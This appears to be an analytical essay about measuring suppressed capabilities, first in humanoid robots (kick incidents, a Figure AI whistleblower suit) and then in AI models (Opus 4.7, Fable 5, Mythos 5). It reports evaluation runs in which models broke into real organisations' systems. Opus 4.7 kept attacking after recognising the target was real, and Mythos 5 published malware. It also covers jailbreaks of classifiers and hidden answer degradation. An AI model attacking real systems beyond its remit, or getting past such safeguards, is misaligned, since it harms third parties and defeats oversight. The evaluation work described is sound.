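In another accident, in December 2025, a G1 that was copying a man's movements kicked him in the groin. OECD's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test* (2025), an entry in its monitor of AI incidents, collects the press coverage. Its summaries variously attribute the kick to a malfunction, a misjudged distance and a delay in copying. One headline calls the man the robot's teleoperator. If that is right, the robot was repeating his own kick slightly late.

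### Why joint torque doesn't give the force of a kick

When nobody has measured a blow, writers often quote the robot's joint torque. Futurism notes that a G1 joint can produce over 100 newton-metres, and concludes that it can easily lift 26 pounds (about 12 kg). Torque is force multiplied by its distance from the joint, so a joint with 100 newton-metres can hold 12 kg at about 0.85 metres, or twice as much at half the distance. Without the length of the limb, readers can't use the torque to work out how much the robot can lift, let alone how hard it can hit.

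EngineAI (2026) advertises a peak torque of 450 newton-metres for the T800. Assuming its leg is 0.9 metres long, the robot could push steadily against a wall from the hip with a force of at most 450 / 0.9 = 500 newtons at the foot. The force of a kick depends mainly on how fast the leg is moving when the foot lands, how much mass is behind it, and how stiff the surfaces are, because the motors have already done most of their work by then.

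The spring model used for robot arms gives a rough estimate of the peak force, v√(μk), which depends on speed, reduced mass and contact stiffness but not on torque. If a leg with an effective mass of 5 kg hits an unprotected chest, the peak force is about 670 newtons at 2 metres per second and 2,000 newtons at 6 metres per second. Padding that makes the contact four times softer halves the force of the faster blow to 1,000 newtons. The same 450 newton-metre joint could produce all three blows.

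A motor with more torque can bring a kicking leg up to speed in a shorter swing. But motors usually lose torque as they spin faster, and the knee, the waist and a step forward can all add speed, so one joint's peak torque isn't enough to work out how fast the foot moves.

A reader can't work out the foot's speed by combining the peak torque with other figures from the brochure either. EngineAI also advertises an "instantaneous joint peak power" of 14,000 watts. Power is torque multiplied by turning speed, so a single joint that reached both peaks at once would turn at 31 radians per second. The foot would then travel at 28 metres per second, or about 100 km/h. That speed is hard to believe, because a man in armour dodged the robot's first kick. The power figure may be the total for several joints, but EngineAI doesn't explain it in its announcement.

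Crash-test engineers measure the force of a blow directly. The *Thor Certification Manual* (2005) describes how to test the head of one type of crash-test dummy. The tester fixes the head's tilt, stops the impactor from moving sideways or rotating, delivers the blow at 2.0 metres per second, and waits at least an hour before the next one. The peak force should be between 4,980 and 6,090 newtons and arrive within 2 to 3 milliseconds. The hypothetical robot arm in the previous section, moving at the same speed, hit a chest with an estimated 894 newtons. Much of the difference comes from what each one hits and how heavy the moving part is, and a motor's specifications include neither.

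### Gruendel v. Figure AI

A lawsuit against Figure AI, a Californian maker of humanoids, involves measurements of this kind. Robert Gruendel became the company's principal robotic safety engineer in October 2024, and Figure dismissed him on 2 September 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) reports that he sued on 21 November in the federal court for the Northern District of California. Nearly everything known about the tests comes from his complaint, and Figure denies his allegations.

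Landymore reports in *Whistleblower Says He Was Fired for Warning Execs That New Robot Could Crush Human Skull* that Gruendel ran impact tests on the Figure 02 (F.02), a model that had also worked on a BMW assembly line. Gruendel alleges that the robot moved at "super-human speed" and that the measured impacts were "twenty times higher than the threshold of pain". He estimated that the force was more than twice that needed to fracture an adult skull.

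The public accounts don't give the raw readings, the speed, or the part of the robot that struck, so the force of the blow is unclear. If Gruendel's threshold of pain was close to the ISO contact limits, for example, twenty times that is 1,300 newtons for the face but 4,400 for the thigh. His claim about the skull is an estimate that depends on where the blow lands and the size of the contact area.

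Even so, such a test is much better evidence than a video. If the readings are genuine, F.02 could hit at least that hard, whatever limits its software had at the time.

Gruendel also alleges that a malfunctioning robot punched a refrigerator, narrowly missing an employee and leaving a gash a quarter-inch (about 6 mm) deep in the stainless-steel door. If the story is true, whatever restrictions the robot had did not stop a dangerous blow that nobody had commanded. The gash is a poor measure of the blow's force, because its depth also depends on the thickness of the steel and the shape of the hand.

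The story also changed as it was retold. Robotics & Automation News (2025), citing Futurism, reported a gash three-quarters of an inch deep, three times the figure in Futurism's article. *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025), a note by the law firm DDG, describes a deep dent instead of a gash, and forces "far exceeding" those needed to fracture a skull.

Gruendel also says he discovered in August 2025 that Figure had removed a safety feature because its chief engineer, Kyle Edelberg, disliked how it looked. According to Mike Kalil's *'Skull-Cracking Force'*, which draws on the complaint, Figure dropped the certification of an emergency stop, and a robot came within two feet of kicking a person in the head. Gruendel claims that managers blocked several safety measures because they would have made the robot look less impressive to investors. If that is right, Figure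 left its robot stronger than was safe because it expected investors to mistake a restriction for a lack of ability.

Figure told CNBC that it had dismissed Gruendel for "poor performance" and that his allegations were "falsehoods" it would "thoroughly discredit in court". Gruendel says the company told him at the time that it was dismissing him because of a change in business direction. According to Kalil, Gruendel had received a raise and a positive review weeks before his dismissal.

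Gruendel is asking for damages and a jury trial. DDG explains that he relies on California laws against retaliation. One protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of the law. Another presumes retaliation if an employer dismisses someone within 90 days of their complaint about working conditions, though the employer can rebut that presumption. The main question is therefore why Figure dismissed him, which a court could decide without determining how hard F.02 can hit.

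The case doesn't seem to have produced a publicly reported ruling, settlement or trial date yet. Figure AI announced in *F.02 Decommission* (30 September 2026) that it had melted down most of the F.02 fleet at a foundry in Finland. It said that maintaining the fleet no longer made sense and that dismantling each robot to protect its hardware designs would have taken too long. The announcement doesn't mention the lawsuit. A few F.02s remain in storage, so someone could still repeat the impact test, but only with Figure's agreement or a court order. Testing the successor, the Figure 03, wouldn't settle the matter because its limbs are padded with foam, according to Mondaq's *Humanoid Robots In The Home*.

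### What an incident report would have to record

Existing records leave out most of what an outsider would need to judge whether a robot could have hurt anyone. In February 2025 a Unitree H1, a larger humanoid, lunged at a spectator at a festival in Tianjin. OECD's *Malfunctioning Humanoid Robot Attacks Festival Attendee* gives the cause as "a programming or sensor error". The entry has categories for the type of harm, the industry and the business function ("marketing and advertisement"), but none for force, speed or who was in control.

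For an outsider to judge a robot's unrestricted strength, a report would have to include:

- the model, its mass and its software version, with the limits on force, torque and speed that were in effect and any recent changes to them;
- whether the robot was following a remote operator, copying someone's movements, playing a fixed routine or running a learned program, and how long any remote signal took to arrive;
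- what the people involved had agreed beforehand, including staged falls and repeated takes;
- the speed and direction of the part that struck, and how much of the robot's mass was behind it;
- the part of the body it hit, and any glove, foam or armour in between;
- the torque in each joint at that moment, next to the most the joint can produce;
- the peak force and the duration of contact, with the instrument that measured them, or a plain statement that nobody measured them;
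- the injury, as a doctor described it;
- who filmed the event, who published it, what they stood to gain, and where to find the uncut recording.

The joint torques would show whether a robot that looked weak was at a software limit, at its motors' physical maximum, or well below both.

Much of this information should already exist. A humanoid's controller has to track its joints many times a second to keep the robot upright, so a manufacturer that saves those readings can reconstruct how fast a kick was and how hard the motors worked to produce it. The manufacturer can then repeat the kick against a crash-test dummy, with and without the original limits.

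## A model trained to be worse at hacking: Claude Opus 4.7

Anyone with a force gauge can check a robot's force limit, but a developer who trains a language model to be worse at some task seldom has a comparable number to publish. In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, whose hacking ability it had tried to reduce during training. Three months later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that the model had broken into a real organisation's systems during a test. Outsiders know the model's test scores and roughly what it did in the break-in, but not how much the training reduced its hacking ability.

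Opus 4.7 was the less capable of two models that Anthropic announced in April 2026. Anthropic presented the other, Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April but decided not to make it generally available. The *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, a long report of test results published with the model, attributes this decision largely to the model's hacking skill. Mythos Preview could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic gave it only to selected partners, for cybersecurity work. It released Opus 4.7 to the public on 16 April, as reported in Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026).

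### What Anthropic announced

In the launch announcement, Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.7's cyber capabilities were not as advanced as those of Mythos Preview, and added in a single parenthesis that during training it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities". Reducing a skill differentially means lowering it while leaving the model's other skills alone. This is hard with hacking because it relies heavily on ordinary programming.

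Anthropic reported trying to make the model worse at hacking, but did not claim that it had succeeded or give the size of any effect. The Decoder ran a headline saying the company was "deliberately scaling back cyber capabilities", which sounds much more as if the attempt had worked, although the article itself stayed close to Anthropic's wording.

Anthropic also added classifiers to block dangerous cyber requests, and invited security professionals to apply for wider access. It wanted to see how the classifiers performed in public use before it released any model as capable as Mythos Preview more widely. Opus 4.7 therefore had one restriction in its parameters and another in the separate classifiers. To remove the restriction in the parameters, Anthropic would have to retrain the model or go back to an earlier copy.

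The announcement doesn't describe how Anthropic made the model worse at hacking. The company could have left material about hacking out of the training data, rewarded the model less for solving hacking tasks, or trained it afterwards to fail at them. The method matters because a little further training might bring back a skill that the model had only learned not to show. *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card 中文版* (花叔, 2026) is a Chinese translation of the model's system card. Its training section covers web data, removing duplicates, and fine-tuning to match the company's written principles, but it doesn't mention reducing the model's hacking ability.

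Axios reported that some users already suspected Anthropic of having "nerfed" Claude to save money or to free computing power for Mythos. Anthropic denied making any changes to redirect computing power. A customer who gets disappointing results on a security task can't tell whether the cause is a safety measure, a cost saving or an ordinary weakness in the model. Results also depend on how much reasoning the customer pays for, and Anthropic changed the default amount in its programming tool on the same day.

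### What the tests measured

*Opus 4.7 Part 1*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, reports the model's results on three hacking tests from its system card. Anthropic describes the easiest, Cybench, as a set of 40 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Opus 4.7 scored 96%, the same as its predecessor, Opus 4.6, and Mythos Preview scored 100%. When scores are this high, the test is poor at detecting a reduction in skill, because a model could become much worse at difficult hacking and still solve nearly all of the challenges.

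CyberGym is a harder test, in which the model has to reproduce known flaws in real software across 1,507 tasks. Opus 4.7 scored 73%, against 74% for Opus 4.6 and 83% for Mythos Preview. The one-point drop from Opus 4.6 is too small to be reliable evidence that the training reduced the model's hacking ability. If each model tried each task once and the tasks were independent, the difference between two such scores would have a standard error of about 1.6 points.

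Changes in how Anthropic runs the test seem to matter more than that. *Section 3*, a summary of the cyber chapter in the Mythos Preview card, gives Opus 4.6 a CyberGym score of 67%. The Opus 4.7 card, published nine days later, gives the same model 74%. Opus 4.6 had presumably not improved at hacking in the meantime, so the seven-point difference probably came from the test set-up.

The third test uses the web browser Firefox 147. According to *Firefox 147*, a part of the same summary, the model receives information about crashes in the component that runs JavaScript and has to turn a crash into a working exploit that copies a secret file. Anthropic runs this component without the browser's other defences, which an attack on an ordinary user would also have to get past. The model makes five attempts at each of 50 categories of crash, for a total of 250. It earns partial credit if it only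 achieves a controlled crash.

Opus 4.7 produced a full exploit in 1.2% of attempts, Opus 4.6 in 0.8%, and Mythos Preview in 72%. If Anthropic again made 250 attempts per model, which fits the percentages, that is three successes, two successes and about 180. But Opus 4.7 got partway in 45.2% of attempts, nearly twice as often as Opus 4.6, at 22.8%. Opus 4.6's own partial rate had risen from about 14% between the two cards, but the difference between the models is well over twice that rise.

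The model's safeguards may also have lowered its scores on these tests. According to 花叔's translation, the card's results come from the final model with its safeguards, unless otherwise noted. In the summary, thezvi doesn't mention whether the hacking tests were an exception. If the classifiers were on and blocked some of the attempts, the scores reflect both the training and the classifiers, which makes the effect of the training even harder to isolate.

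### The missing twin

Mythos Preview is a stronger model than Opus 4.7 in general, so the gap between them at hacking doesn't measure how much training reduced Opus 4.7's ability. Anthropic describes Mythos Preview as substantially beyond all its earlier models in many areas, including software engineering and reasoning, so it would have beaten Opus 4.7 at hacking even if nobody had tried to make Opus 4.7 worse at it.

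What an outsider needs is a twin, meaning a copy of Opus 4.7 that had all of the same training except the reduction. Write M for Mythos Preview's score on a test, O for Opus 4.7's and T for the twin's. Then

M − O = (M − T) + (T − O)

The left side is the visible gap. On the right, M − T is the ordinary difference in ability and T − O is the effect of the reduction. On CyberGym, the visible gap is 10 points. The reduction accounts for none of it if the twin would have scored 73%, and all of it if the twin would have scored 83%. Anthropic published no score for a twin.

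The model's progress on other tests gives a rough estimate of T. Opus 4.7 usually scores between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. If it covered much less of the gap between them on hacking than on other tests, that would suggest its hacking ability was reduced. The Decoder gives scores for SWE-bench Pro, a programming test, and 花叔's translation includes several AI research tasks. The last column here is calculated from the scores.

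| Test | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | Mythos Preview | Share of the distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 74% | 73% | 83% | Below zero |
| Firefox, full exploits | 0.8% | 1.2% | 72% | Under 1% |
| Firefox, full or partial | about 23% | about 46% | 84% | 38% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 53.4% | 64.3% | 77.8% | 45% |
| Writing a compiler | 65.8% | 71.1% | 77.2% | 46% |
| Speeding up the training of a language model | 34× | 40.8× | 61.8× | 25% |
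| Training a four-legged robot | 21.0 | 26.5 | 30.9 | 56% |
| Speeding up low-level code | 190× | 372× | 399× | 87% |

On the five tests unrelated to hacking, Opus 4.7 covered between 25% and 87% of the gap. If a version not trained to be worse at hacking had done the same on CyberGym, it would have scored between 76% and 82%, which would mean the training lowered the score by 3 to 9 points. This is the best evidence in the published figures that the training had an effect.

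The one-point fall on CyberGym isn't very strong evidence, because new models don't improve evenly across tasks. Opus 4.7 also did worse than Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a test of searching the web, falling from 83.7% to 79.3% on Anthropic's launch chart, and slightly worse at designing RNA sequences. Anthropic didn't announce that it had reduced the model's web-searching ability. If the BrowseComp score could fall by more than four points for some unrelated reason, the smaller fall on CyberGym needs no special explanation.

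On the Firefox test, partial results rose about as much as one would expect from the model's general progress, while full exploits stayed near zero. A reduction across all hacking skills should have held down the partial results too, so perhaps it affected only the last and most dangerous part of the work. But ordinary weakness could produce the same pattern, because an exploit fails unless every step works. If a full exploit takes ten steps, a model that gets each step right 65% of the time completes about 1% of its exploits, while one that gets each step right 97% of the time completes about 74%. Those figures are close to the actual scores of Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, even though the example assumes no suppression. If Opus 4.7 without the reduction would have gotten each step right 80% of the time, it would have completed about 11% of its exploits, and the reduction would have removed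 about nine-tenths of its successes. The published scores are compatible with either a large reduction or none.

Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, had a similar profile. According to thezvi's *Claude Opus 5*, the model had almost as many partial successes on the Firefox test as the stronger Mythos 5, but far fewer full ones. Anthropic describes it as a general-purpose model "not specifically trained for cyber tasks", which is not the same as training it to be worse at them. Many crashes and few finished exploits are therefore not a reliable sign that a developer has reduced a model's hacking ability.

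Anthropic could make the comparison because it saves copies of a model at various points during training. It could take a copy from before the reduction, continue training it without that step, and run both models through the same tests with the same software. Testing both on ordinary programming as well would show whether the reduction affected hacking more than programming in general. Anthropic could then briefly train both models further on hacking problems. If the reduced model quickly caught up with the other, it had the skill all along. Anthropic may well have some of these figures already, perhaps for smaller models, since a company experimenting with a reduction needs something to compare the result with.

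It is unclear whether Anthropic used the method again. The training section of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, which came out six weeks after Opus 4.7, doesn't mention reducing the model's hacking ability. But neither does the equivalent section for Opus 4.7, so the omission is poor evidence. Without safeguards, Opus 4.8 was somewhat more capable than Opus 4.7 on most of the hacking tests. With safeguards on, the two performed about equally, so those results alone would not have shown the improvement.

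By September 2026, Anthropic was relying on filters to block risky requests to a much more capable model, Fable 5.1. Anthropic describes Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as having the strongest cyber capabilities of any models it had released.

### Three break-ins during testing

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then searched its records for similar incidents, reviewing 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. On 30 July it reported that six of these runs, involving three organisations and three models, had ended in unauthorised access to real systems.

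All six were capture-the-flag challenges. An outside firm, Irregular, ran the test environment. Anthropic told the model in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. The instructions set no limits on where the model could look for the flag.

Opus 4.7 was responsible for four of the runs, all in the same challenge. Irregular had invented a target company whose name happened to match a real website's domain name. The model had trouble reaching the simulated company, found the real one on the internet, and attacked that instead. It obtained passwords and other credentials, and got into a database with several hundred rows of the organisation's live data. Anthropic considers this the most serious of the three incidents. In all four runs, the model eventually acknowledged in its written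 reasoning that the system was real, but continued the attack.

Mythos 5, a later model, uploaded malicious software to a public registry from which programmers download code. The software was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company. The model collected the company's credentials and used them to get further into its systems. Early in the run, the model had reasoned that publishing the software would be unacceptable if the internet was real. It then concluded that it was in a simulation after all, partly because the computer's clock showed the year as 2026.

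In the remaining run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company's application. It later found that the machine had no connection to the challenge, concluded that the target was real, and stopped.

Anthropic had turned off its classifiers and its usual misuse monitoring to measure what the models themselves could do. It had left their safety training in place, so these were not the helpful-only versions it keeps for some tests. Turning off the classifiers also would not have undone a reduction in hacking ability that training had built into the model's parameters. Anthropic doesn't specify which version of Opus 4.7 was tested, but the earliest incidents date from April, the month of the release, so some runs may have used a copy from before training was complete.

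### Easy targets

Anthropic reports that all three models used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, and found no complex vulnerabilities. The two organisations that the company had reached by 30 July hadn't noticed the intrusions.

This is why the Firefox score didn't predict what happened. Making a model less skilled protects only the targets it could break into before and now can't. Suppose target difficulty and attacker skill are measured on the same scale from 0 to 100, and an attack succeeds when skill is at least as high as difficulty. Training that lowers a model's skill from 60 to 45 protects the targets between 45 and 60. A system with a weak password might be at 10, so it would be just as exposed after the training as before. Opus 4.7 didn't need to write a full exploit for Firefox in these four runs, though it could hardly ever do so.

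An attacker that can search widely also needs less skill, because it doesn't have to break into any particular system. If only one target in a thousand has an obvious weakness, a list of 9,000 will contain about nine. The internal model did not need to break into the others. Developers who want to know how much harm a weakened model could do should test it against many poorly defended systems, as well as a few difficult ones.

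The incidents are an equally limited measure of what the models could do at their best. A model that gets in with a weak password has shown only as much ability as the task required, like the robot with the empty trolley. Their techniques alone make Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 look about equally good at hacking, although Mythos 5 came from a much stronger line of models.

Mythos 5 was quite persistent. To publish its software it needed an account, which required an email address, and getting one at first seemed to require a phone number. It tried several ways of getting money to pay for a number, failed, and then found an email provider that didn't require one. The Firefox test doesn't measure this kind of work, so a model could get much better at overcoming such everyday obstacles without any change in its score.

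### Why one model stopped

Training reduced Opus 4.7's hacking ability, but making a model less skilled doesn't necessarily make it more careful. Whether it would stop on finding that its target was real depended on its propensities. Safety training was supposed to make the model cautious, but in these four runs it didn't make it cautious enough.

Anthropic notes that only the newest of the three models stopped on its own, and that this fits a pattern of more advanced models behaving better. It also warns that these were isolated incidents, not a controlled comparison, and that it would need more testing to be confident. The warning is justified because each model faced a different challenge and found different evidence that its target was real. The internal model found a machine that plainly had nothing to do with its task, while Opus 4.7 found a company with the right name. Two of the models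 also appear only once each, so a second run might have ended differently.

The total of 141,006 runs doesn't help much with this question. Six incidents in that many runs is about one in 23,500, but a model can attack a real company only if it can reach one and has some reason to confuse it with the target, and Anthropic doesn't report how many runs met both conditions. The useful figure would be how many times Opus 4.7 attempted the challenge with the confusing company name, because four break-ins in five attempts would be much more worrying than four in a thousand.

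Anthropic's explanation of the models' behaviour is also open to question. Anthropic argues that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models were doing what they had been told and had been misinformed about where they were. It adds that when a model recognised a system as real, it continued because it assumed the system was part of the challenge. But Anthropic describes that reasoning in only two of Opus 4.7's four runs, and does not explain why the model continued in the other two.

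The company also maintains that the safeguards on its generally available models would have blocked what these models did. That is plausible, since the classifiers are meant to stop this kind of activity, and an outsider could test it by running the recorded attacks through them. The claim covers ordinary customers of Opus 4.7 but is less reassuring about security professionals, who according to thezvi can apply to have some of the classifiers switched off. For those exempted, safety depends more on the model's training, which failed here.

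When Anthropic disclosed the incidents, it was in talks about a review by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. METR would have access to all of the transcripts and some access to the models. About a month later, Anthropic still described the review as planned. With that access, METR could restart each run from the moment when evidence of a real target appeared, let all three models continue from there many times, and count how often each one stopped.

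## One model released in two strengths: Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Outsiders could not measure how much training had weakened Opus 4.7 at hacking, because Anthropic published no scores for an unweakened copy. Two months later, on 9 June 2026, the company released a single model under two names, with different restrictions. The public got Claude Fable 5, with classifiers that block or redirect requests in sensitive fields. Vetted partners got Claude Mythos 5, with some of those classifiers switched off. Anthropic confirms in the system card that the two have the same parameters, so any difference between their scores on the same test should come from the classifiers or chance.

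Mythos 5 went first to members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for organisations that defend important software. In its launch post, Anthropic also promised selected biologists access with the biology and chemistry classifiers lifted but the hacking classifiers still in place, which means there are more than two strengths. Mythos 5 has the same safety training as Fable 5 and may hold back on some tasks because of it, so its scores are a lower bound on what the underlying model can do.

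### What happens to a flagged request

Anthropic screens for hacking in two stages. A probe checks all traffic by reading the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Conversations that look suspicious go to a separate language model that Anthropic trained as a classifier. Anthropic uses both results to decide whether to block the request.

In Anthropic's own apps, Claude Opus 4.8, the company's next most capable model, answers blocked requests, and the user gets a notice. Programmers who use the API, the interface through which other software sends requests to the model, by default get a refusal with a category for the reason. They can resend the request to Opus 4.8 or turn on automatic fallback. The Decoder notes that rerouted requests are still billed.

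Hacking requests must reach Fable 5 before they can be flagged, because the probe that checks them uses Fable's own activations. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, is therefore wrong about these requests when it states that flagged prompts never reached the model. In one hacking test, the classifiers intervened after an average of 27 turns, by which time Fable had already done some of the work.

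The launch post lists three restricted fields: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training another model on Claude's answers). A fourth, frontier AI development, appeared only in the system card. The cyber classifiers also block work that could serve either attackers or defenders. Anthropic recommends Opus 4.8 for such work, with access through a verification programme.

The biology restriction is even broader. Earlier Claude models blocked a narrow set of questions about bioweapons, but Fable 5 hands over most requests in biology and chemistry. Anthropic defends this partly by citing a test in which its models predicted how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's shell. They did better than specialised protein models, without any training for the task. Gene therapies use such viruses, but the same skill could help someone design a dangerous one. Anthropic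 admits that the classifiers also catch harmless requests, which it accepted to release the model sooner.

Anthropic said that fallback occurs in under 5% of sessions, but a session can contain many requests. If each session has 20 requests and the classifiers independently flag one request in 400, about 5% of sessions will include a fallback even though Fable answers 99.75% of requests.

Evaluators usually measure fallback by task. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that ranks AI models, recorded fallback in about 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index, mostly on science questions. On GDPval-AA, its test of everyday professional work, the rate was 2%. These rates don't contradict Anthropic's figure, because exam questions include far more biology than ordinary use does.

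### The arithmetic of a mixed score

When Opus 4.8 answers some of the questions, the result is a weighted average of two models. Write q for the share of tasks handed down, "strong" for the stronger model's score on the tasks it keeps, and "weak" for the weaker model's score on the rest:

S = (1 − q) × strong + q × weak

Suppose the classifiers flag 4% of a general benchmark, on which the stronger model scores 80 and the weaker one 70:

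S = 0.96 × 80 + 0.04 × 70 = 79.6

Fallback lowers the score by 0.4 points here, which few readers of a leaderboard would notice. In general, if the flagged tasks are typical of the test, it lowers the score by q × (strong − weak). The drop is therefore largest when the classifiers flag many of the tasks and the weaker model is much worse at them.

The Firefox 147 test, in which a model tries to turn browser crashes into working exploits, meets both conditions. Without safeguards, Mythos 5 produced a full exploit in 221 of 250 attempts, or 88.4%. Opus 4.8 did so in 8.8% of its attempts. These percentages don't measure hacking ability in general.

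Anthropic reported no score for Fable 5 on its hacking tests. It reasoned that the classifiers fired so consistently that Fable would perform almost exactly like Opus 4.8. The best published figure for q comes from a different test, ExploitBench, in which a model tries to exploit 41 known flaws in the JavaScript engine of the Chrome browser. The classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts, or 99.3%. If they flagged the same share on the Firefox test, then

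S = 0.007 × 88.4 + 0.993 × 8.8 ≈ 9.4%

The next table applies the same q to two other tests from the system card. OSS-Fuzz is Anthropic's test of finding and exploiting unknown flaws in open-source software. Its figures are for attempts that gained at least the ability to write to a program's memory.

| Test | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 with fallback (estimate) | Points lost to fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
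| CyberGym | 83.8% | 78.1% | 78.1% | 5.7 |
| OSS-Fuzz | 32.4% | 18.2% | 18.3% | 14.1 |
| Firefox 147, full exploits | 88.4% | 8.8% | 9.4% | 79.0 |

Someone who looked only at CyberGym would think the classifiers made little difference, although they would be blocking nearly everything in all three tests.

An outsider who knows q and the weaker model's score can try to run the formula backwards:

strong = (S − q × weak) / (1 − q)

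This works well when q is 4%, because an error of one point in S becomes an error of 1.04 points in the answer, but when q is 99.3% the same error becomes about 137 points. Fable's score on a hacking test is therefore almost useless as evidence about Mythos, even for someone who knows exactly how the fallback works.

The estimates also assume that Opus 4.8 starts each task from the beginning. If it takes over after Fable has worked for 27 turns, it may do better. Anthropic avoided this problem in its launch post by running Fable 5 in a mode that blocks flagged requests instead of passing them to Opus 4.8, and reported that Fable made no progress on the hacking tasks. In that mode Opus 4.8 contributes nothing to the score, which would put the Firefox estimate at about 0.6%. The same parameters could score 88%, 9% or under 1% on one test, depending on the settings.

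Anthropic didn't try to evade the classifiers in those tests, though an attacker would. It tested evasion separately, on tasks that Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 could usually complete, so that a failure would point to the safeguards rather than a lack of skill. In over 1,000 hours of attempts, participants in an external bug bounty found no universal jailbreak, one that would unlock most or all hacking tasks at once. Testers from the UK's AI Security Institute found a way past the classifiers for single questions within a few hours. After about two more days, they could sometimes get several steps of an automated attack through, but couldn't reliably complete long tasks.

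Jailbreaks work by lowering q. If a jailbreak got 10% of the Firefox attempts past the classifiers, the estimated score would rise from 9.4% to about 17%.

### How outside evaluators scored Fable 5

The public had no access to Mythos 5, so most independent evaluators had to test Fable 5. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* distinguishes "pure" evaluations, which are meant to exclude Opus 4.8 from the result, from "practical" ones, which score the model as customers use it.

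Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5 before release with fallback turned on. The model scored 64.9 on the Intelligence Index and ranked first, 3.5 points ahead of Opus 4.8. If the index behaves like a simple average, solving the formula with q at 8% gives about 65.2 for the model without fallback. By that estimate, fallback lowered the score by only about 0.3 points and didn't change the ranking.

Vals AI, another testing company, scored Fable 5 both with fallback and with every refusal counted as a failure. On its overall index, the two scores were 75.14% and 74.92%. But on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, counting refusals as failures lowered the score from 93.18% to 55.56% and moved Fable from second place to 94th. The 37.6-point difference is the share of questions that Fable refused and Opus 4.8 then answered correctly. Neither GPQA score is a good measure of how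 much science Fable knows, since the higher one includes many correct answers from Opus 4.8 and the lower one treats refusals as wrong answers.

Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks that a model carries out by itself, separated the two models' work. It ran Fable 5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which records a switch to Opus 4.8 in a log entry outside the answer, so the evaluators had to search the logs. On tasks that Fable completed alone, it passed 22.8%, against 23.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 15.8% for Opus 4.8. On tasks that the safeguards diverted, the pass rate was 17.6%. Over all tasks, which is the practical comparison, Fable scored 22.0% and GPT-5.5 scored 24.0%, so GPT-5.5's lead was two percentage points instead of one.

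Those figures are not quite consistent. A weighted average of 22.8% and 17.6% is 22.0% only if the safeguards diverted about 15% of the tasks, but the article gives a refusal rate of about 35%. The evaluators may have counted refusals and diverted tasks differently.

The best way for outsiders to measure Fable is probably to score only the tasks it completed alone, as long as they score other models on the same tasks. This still can't show how Fable would have done on the remaining tasks, which are mostly in biology and hacking, where its abilities are of most concern.

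The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a series of abstract reasoning tests, produced no score because Anthropic required all user inputs to be retained for 30 days and the foundation didn't want to hand over its private questions. An observer could easily mistake a missing leaderboard entry for a poor result that somebody chose not to publish.

Leaderboards now mark such scores. By July, Artificial Analysis was listing the model as "Claude Fable 5 (with fallback)", and the entries in its *Claude Fable 5.1 vs Claude Opus 5* carry the words "Default Fallback". Readers can tell from the label that the score is a mixture, but they also need q for that test and the test's date, because Anthropic can adjust the classifiers at any time without changing the model's name.

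### A restriction that users could not see

Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the fourth restriction was on page 13 of the 319-page system card. It applied to requests aimed at developing frontier language models, such as requests to build systems that prepare training data or to design AI chips. Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but less effectively than it could, and the user wouldn't be told.

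*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) reproduces the passage, which Anthropic has since withdrawn. In it, the company said it might weaken the answers by altering the user's prompt before the model received it, by using steering vectors to push the model's internal activations in a chosen direction, or by fine-tuning that adjusts only a small number of parameters.

Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If 0.1% of organisations each sent an average amount of traffic, the restriction would affect 30% of their requests. They probably send much more than average, which would lower that share. Even so, the restriction would have affected far more than 0.03% of an affected laboratory's requests.

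Anthropic said it restricted this work because Fable might speed up other developers, who could then build equally dangerous systems without comparable safeguards. Its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, but that does little to stop people willing to break the terms. Anthropic also had an obvious commercial motive. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thezvi considers that motive legitimate but calls the hidden restriction a serious mistake.

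Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes Anthropic's technical reasons for secrecy. The company said a visible safeguard takes time to build because it has to withstand probing, while an invisible one could have a narrower target, which let Anthropic release the model quickly with few false positives.

*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* explains why probing works. Automated jailbreaking tools rewrite a prompt repeatedly, using each block or success to guide the next attempt. A slightly worse answer helps them much less than a notice that the classifier has fired. But the essay also raises the question of why Anthropic didn't use hidden weakening for hacking, where misuse seems more dangerous, if it is safer than a visible block. One possible answer is that it would be worse for defenders than a refusal. If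 a security team asked Fable to check its software and a deliberately poor search found nothing, the team might wrongly conclude that the software was safe.

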